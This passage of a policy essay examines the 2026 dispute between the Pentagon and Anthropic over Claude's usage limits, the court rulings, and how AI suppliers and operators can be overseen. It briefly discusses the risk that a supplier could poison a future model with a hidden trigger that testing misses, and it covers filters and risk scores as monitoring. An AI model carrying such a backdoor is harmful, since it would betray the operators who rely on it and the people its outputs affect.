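OpenAI says it doesn't train on business data by default. That promise doesn't fully answer Mensch's accusation, because a product manager could learn a lot from usage reports without training a model on them. Even under a no-retention contract, the developer keeps billing records, which show which customers are growing and which models they use. OpenAI sells a coding tool that competes with its customer Cursor, but it could have seen that programmers would pay for one without reading Cursor's prompts.

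Other industries have faced the same suspicion. The European Commission accused Amazon of using confidential data from independent sellers on its marketplace to help its own retail business, and in 2022 Amazon made a binding promise not to. That case makes the fear reasonable, but it isn't evidence against any AI developer. Such evidence could include internal documents, or a developer's product that copied something a customer had disclosed only in its prompts.

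Mensch has also urged France not to let Anthropic's Mythos scan the army's software for flaws. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, he said this would create a dependency that would be almost impossible to reverse. But he also said that Mistral's models, or Chinese ones, could find the same flaws, in which case the army could presumably switch suppliers easily. Confidentiality would have been a better argument. If a hosted model found 50 unrepaired flaws in military software, a list of them would be on a foreign company's servers, at least briefly, and an American court or agency might be able to demand it.

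Most companies have less to lose than an army and can protect themselves with a contract. The contract should forbid the developer from using their prompts, or statistics drawn from them, to design competing products, and should let an outside auditor see who has opened their logs. The auditor could not know what an employee was thinking, but could find out whether the people building a rival product had looked at the customer's data.

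## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, ran Claude on systems where Anthropic could not read the prompts. That gave the department much of the privacy of a customer with an isolated copy of a model. But its terms with Anthropic still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without a person deciding. In early 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. When the company refused, the government tried to shut it out of all federal work.

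### From a contract to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), weapons development.

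In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all the department's AI contracts.

That month an Anthropic executive asked a military software supplier about Claude's use in an operation, which press reports identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Defence officials began to question whether they could rely on Claude in combat. Amodei assured them that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the department has not cited anything the company did to stop it.

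On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. If Amodei did not, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply the government. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this ban had no basis in statute. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and that week the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. On 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment,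 emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 defence procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
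| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September, by two judges to one |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Effect | Strikes down one designation and the wider bans | Department can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in work for the department |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She noted that the government had later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She had already written in March that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command, as Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reports.

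A majority of the Washington judges held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude simply by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. They therefore did not need to find any fear of sabotage. They had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but thought that only what a supplier does to its product matters under the law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

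Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading all the department's AI suppliers manipulate their products. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). That is somewhat overstated, because the Secretary must also find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But those findings are a weak limit if courts accept them with little explanation.

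Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant the request. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. For now, other federal agencies can still buy from Anthropic.

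### What a supplier can enforce

Most of the ways a developer can limit a customer's use of its model depend on seeing the customer's requests or running the server. The Pentagon used a special version of Claude called Claude Gov, and the California court's findings show that Anthropic had little control over it.

| Method | Hosted commercial model | Claude Gov on a classified system |
|---|---|---|
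| Contract | Anthropic can look for violations and end the agreement | Still binding, but Anthropic cannot see violations |
| Training | Model refuses some requests | Model can still refuse some requests |
| Filters | Can block requests as they arrive | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and block nothing |
| Cutting off access | Takes effect at once | Impossible for an installed copy |
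| Withholding the next model | Possible | Possible, but the old copy keeps working |

Training is the only technical restraint that stays with the model wherever it is deployed, and it is badly suited to enforcing Anthropic's two limits. If an analyst asks Claude to summarise one person's movements from phone records, the request looks the same whether that person is a suspect named in a warrant or one of ten million people on a list. A model trained to accept such requests could help with mass surveillance one person at a time, but training it to refuse them would also block legitimate investigations. The contract could distinguish between these uses, but Anthropic would probably learn of a breach only from a leak or a news report.

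This may explain why the courts described Anthropic's power so differently. Lin found that the company could not technically enforce its military usage policy, while the Washington majority stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude. Both can be right, since a model can refuse some tasks without being able to recognise the two that Anthropic cared most about.

The government's account of the danger changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The government eventually said that access to a running model was not its "true concern". It now feared that Anthropic might poison a future version.

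Lin answered that the department tests every new model and decides when to install it. Those tests could miss a hidden trigger, as they could with GLM-5.2. But the government also conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model. The worry therefore gives the department good reason to inspect how all its suppliers train their models, but little reason to exclude only one.

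### Should a supplier limit a lawful government?

The department bases its argument on democracy. Voters can remove a president, and courts can stop a government that breaks the law, but the public has no say in a company's terms of service. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. According to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*, the department said it couldn't let a private company dictate how its tools are used in an emergency.

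Officers also have to know before an operation that their equipment will do what they ask. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the Trump-aligned America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. But he objects to a supplier that remains essential to a mission while keeping control over lawful uses, because that creates uncertainty.

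Anthropic answered that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. It was also willing to lose the Pentagon as a customer, since Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Surveillance is the hardest case for the department. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told the Senate that it had searched purchased location data from Americans' phones without warrants five times in two and a half years. Suppose an agency lawfully bought the records of 100 million phones. If an analyst needed an hour to review each phone's records, the work would occupy 50,000 people for a year. If a model needed a minute, 10,000 copies could finish in a week. Legislators who left such purchases legal may never have considered review on this scale, because no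 agency had the staff for it. A use may therefore be lawful only because nobody has yet voted on it, which weakens the claim that elected officials have decided the question.

Anthropic's limits are hardest to defend in an emergency. Suppose 200 drones are approaching a warship and the crew has 30 seconds to respond. Nobody could approve each shot in that time, let alone ask a supplier for permission. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If so, it was a terrible proposal, although Anthropic may have meant it as a concession.

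The reliability argument also supports a narrower limit than the one Anthropic kept. A model that identifies 99% of objects correctly will get about two of the 200 wrong. Such a mistake might waste a missile far out at sea, but it could bring down a passenger plane near a busy airport. A limit based on the setting and the tested error rate would fit the danger better than a ban on the whole category.

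Still, a ban on using Claude would not leave the ship defenceless, because navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades without language models. A supplier that states its limits in advance gives the military time to buy something else, whereas one that objected halfway through an operation would endanger lives. Anthropic stated its limits in advance, and the department had worked under the same limits since it began using Claude.

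The department is right that it should choose its own weapons and shouldn't have to rely on a supplier whose terms it rejects, and Anthropic may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. Neither position justifies trying to stop unrelated companies from doing business with Anthropic. The department has a better case for restricting contractors' use of Claude on department projects, because ending its own contract with Anthropic would not remove Claude from systems that contractors build for it.

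### What other developers accepted

Anthropic's refusal did little to restrict the department's supply of AI. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, reports that by 1 May 2026 the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. His January order implies that the eight companies accepted "any lawful use", but their full contracts do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell what other terms they agreed to.

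OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He had just lost the customer to a rival, so he was not a neutral judge. If OpenAI controls the layer and it can block requests, the department has accepted a stronger restraint than Anthropic's contract imposed. But the department can remove that restraint whenever it wants if it controls the layer itself.

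Anthropic's refusal also complicates the view that it keeps its safety promises only when the burden is manageable. It expected the full set of measures to cost billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and over 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. The refusal also had benefits. Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use of Claude. Other developers will have noticed both effects, but the threat of exclusion probably matters more to those that depend heavily on government work.

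### Who checks the operator

The department's control over its copy of Claude protected the department from Anthropic, but it didn't protect an American whose phone records the model might process, or a civilian near a target. These people have no contract with either side. Anthropic's limits were meant to protect them, but the company couldn't see whether the department followed those limits, and the department can now buy from suppliers that may not have asked for any. The department has its own rules, including a directive on autonomous weapons, but the Secretary can rewrite a directive much as a developer can rewrite a safety policy.

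Courts are the most independent check, but they can act only when someone brings a case. Anthropic could sue because it knew what the government had done to it, while people under secret surveillance usually don't know they are being watched. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to an American surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. Judges also hesitate to interfere with the military. When the Washington court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

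Congress could settle the underlying dispute by deciding which uses are lawful. It could require a warrant before an agency uses AI to combine purchased data about Americans, and set testing standards for autonomous weapons. These rules would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used, including an open-weight model with no supplier to object.

Congress is less dependable as a day-to-day supervisor. The 2010 law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees which milder measures he had considered before designating Anthropic and why they would not work. He sent six identical letters that discussed no milder measures, and Congress did not ask for more. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. But a supplier that can't see how the department uses its model has little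 to report about misuse.

Inspectors with security clearances could see information that Anthropic could not. The department has an inspector general, but President Trump dismissed the person in that job in January 2025, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, is better protected because its head serves a 15-year term and the president cannot dismiss him. To do this work, it would need technical staff and a clear legal right to the records.

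Claude Gov already produces some of those records, because it gives prompts risk scores that Anthropic cannot see. The scores would probably miss surveillance made up of millions of ordinary-looking requests, so inspectors should also count how many Americans' records a model processes each month and compare that number with the number of warrants. If an agency had 400 warrants and its model had processed the records of four million people, inspectors would know that Congress should ask why, even if they didn't understand the model.
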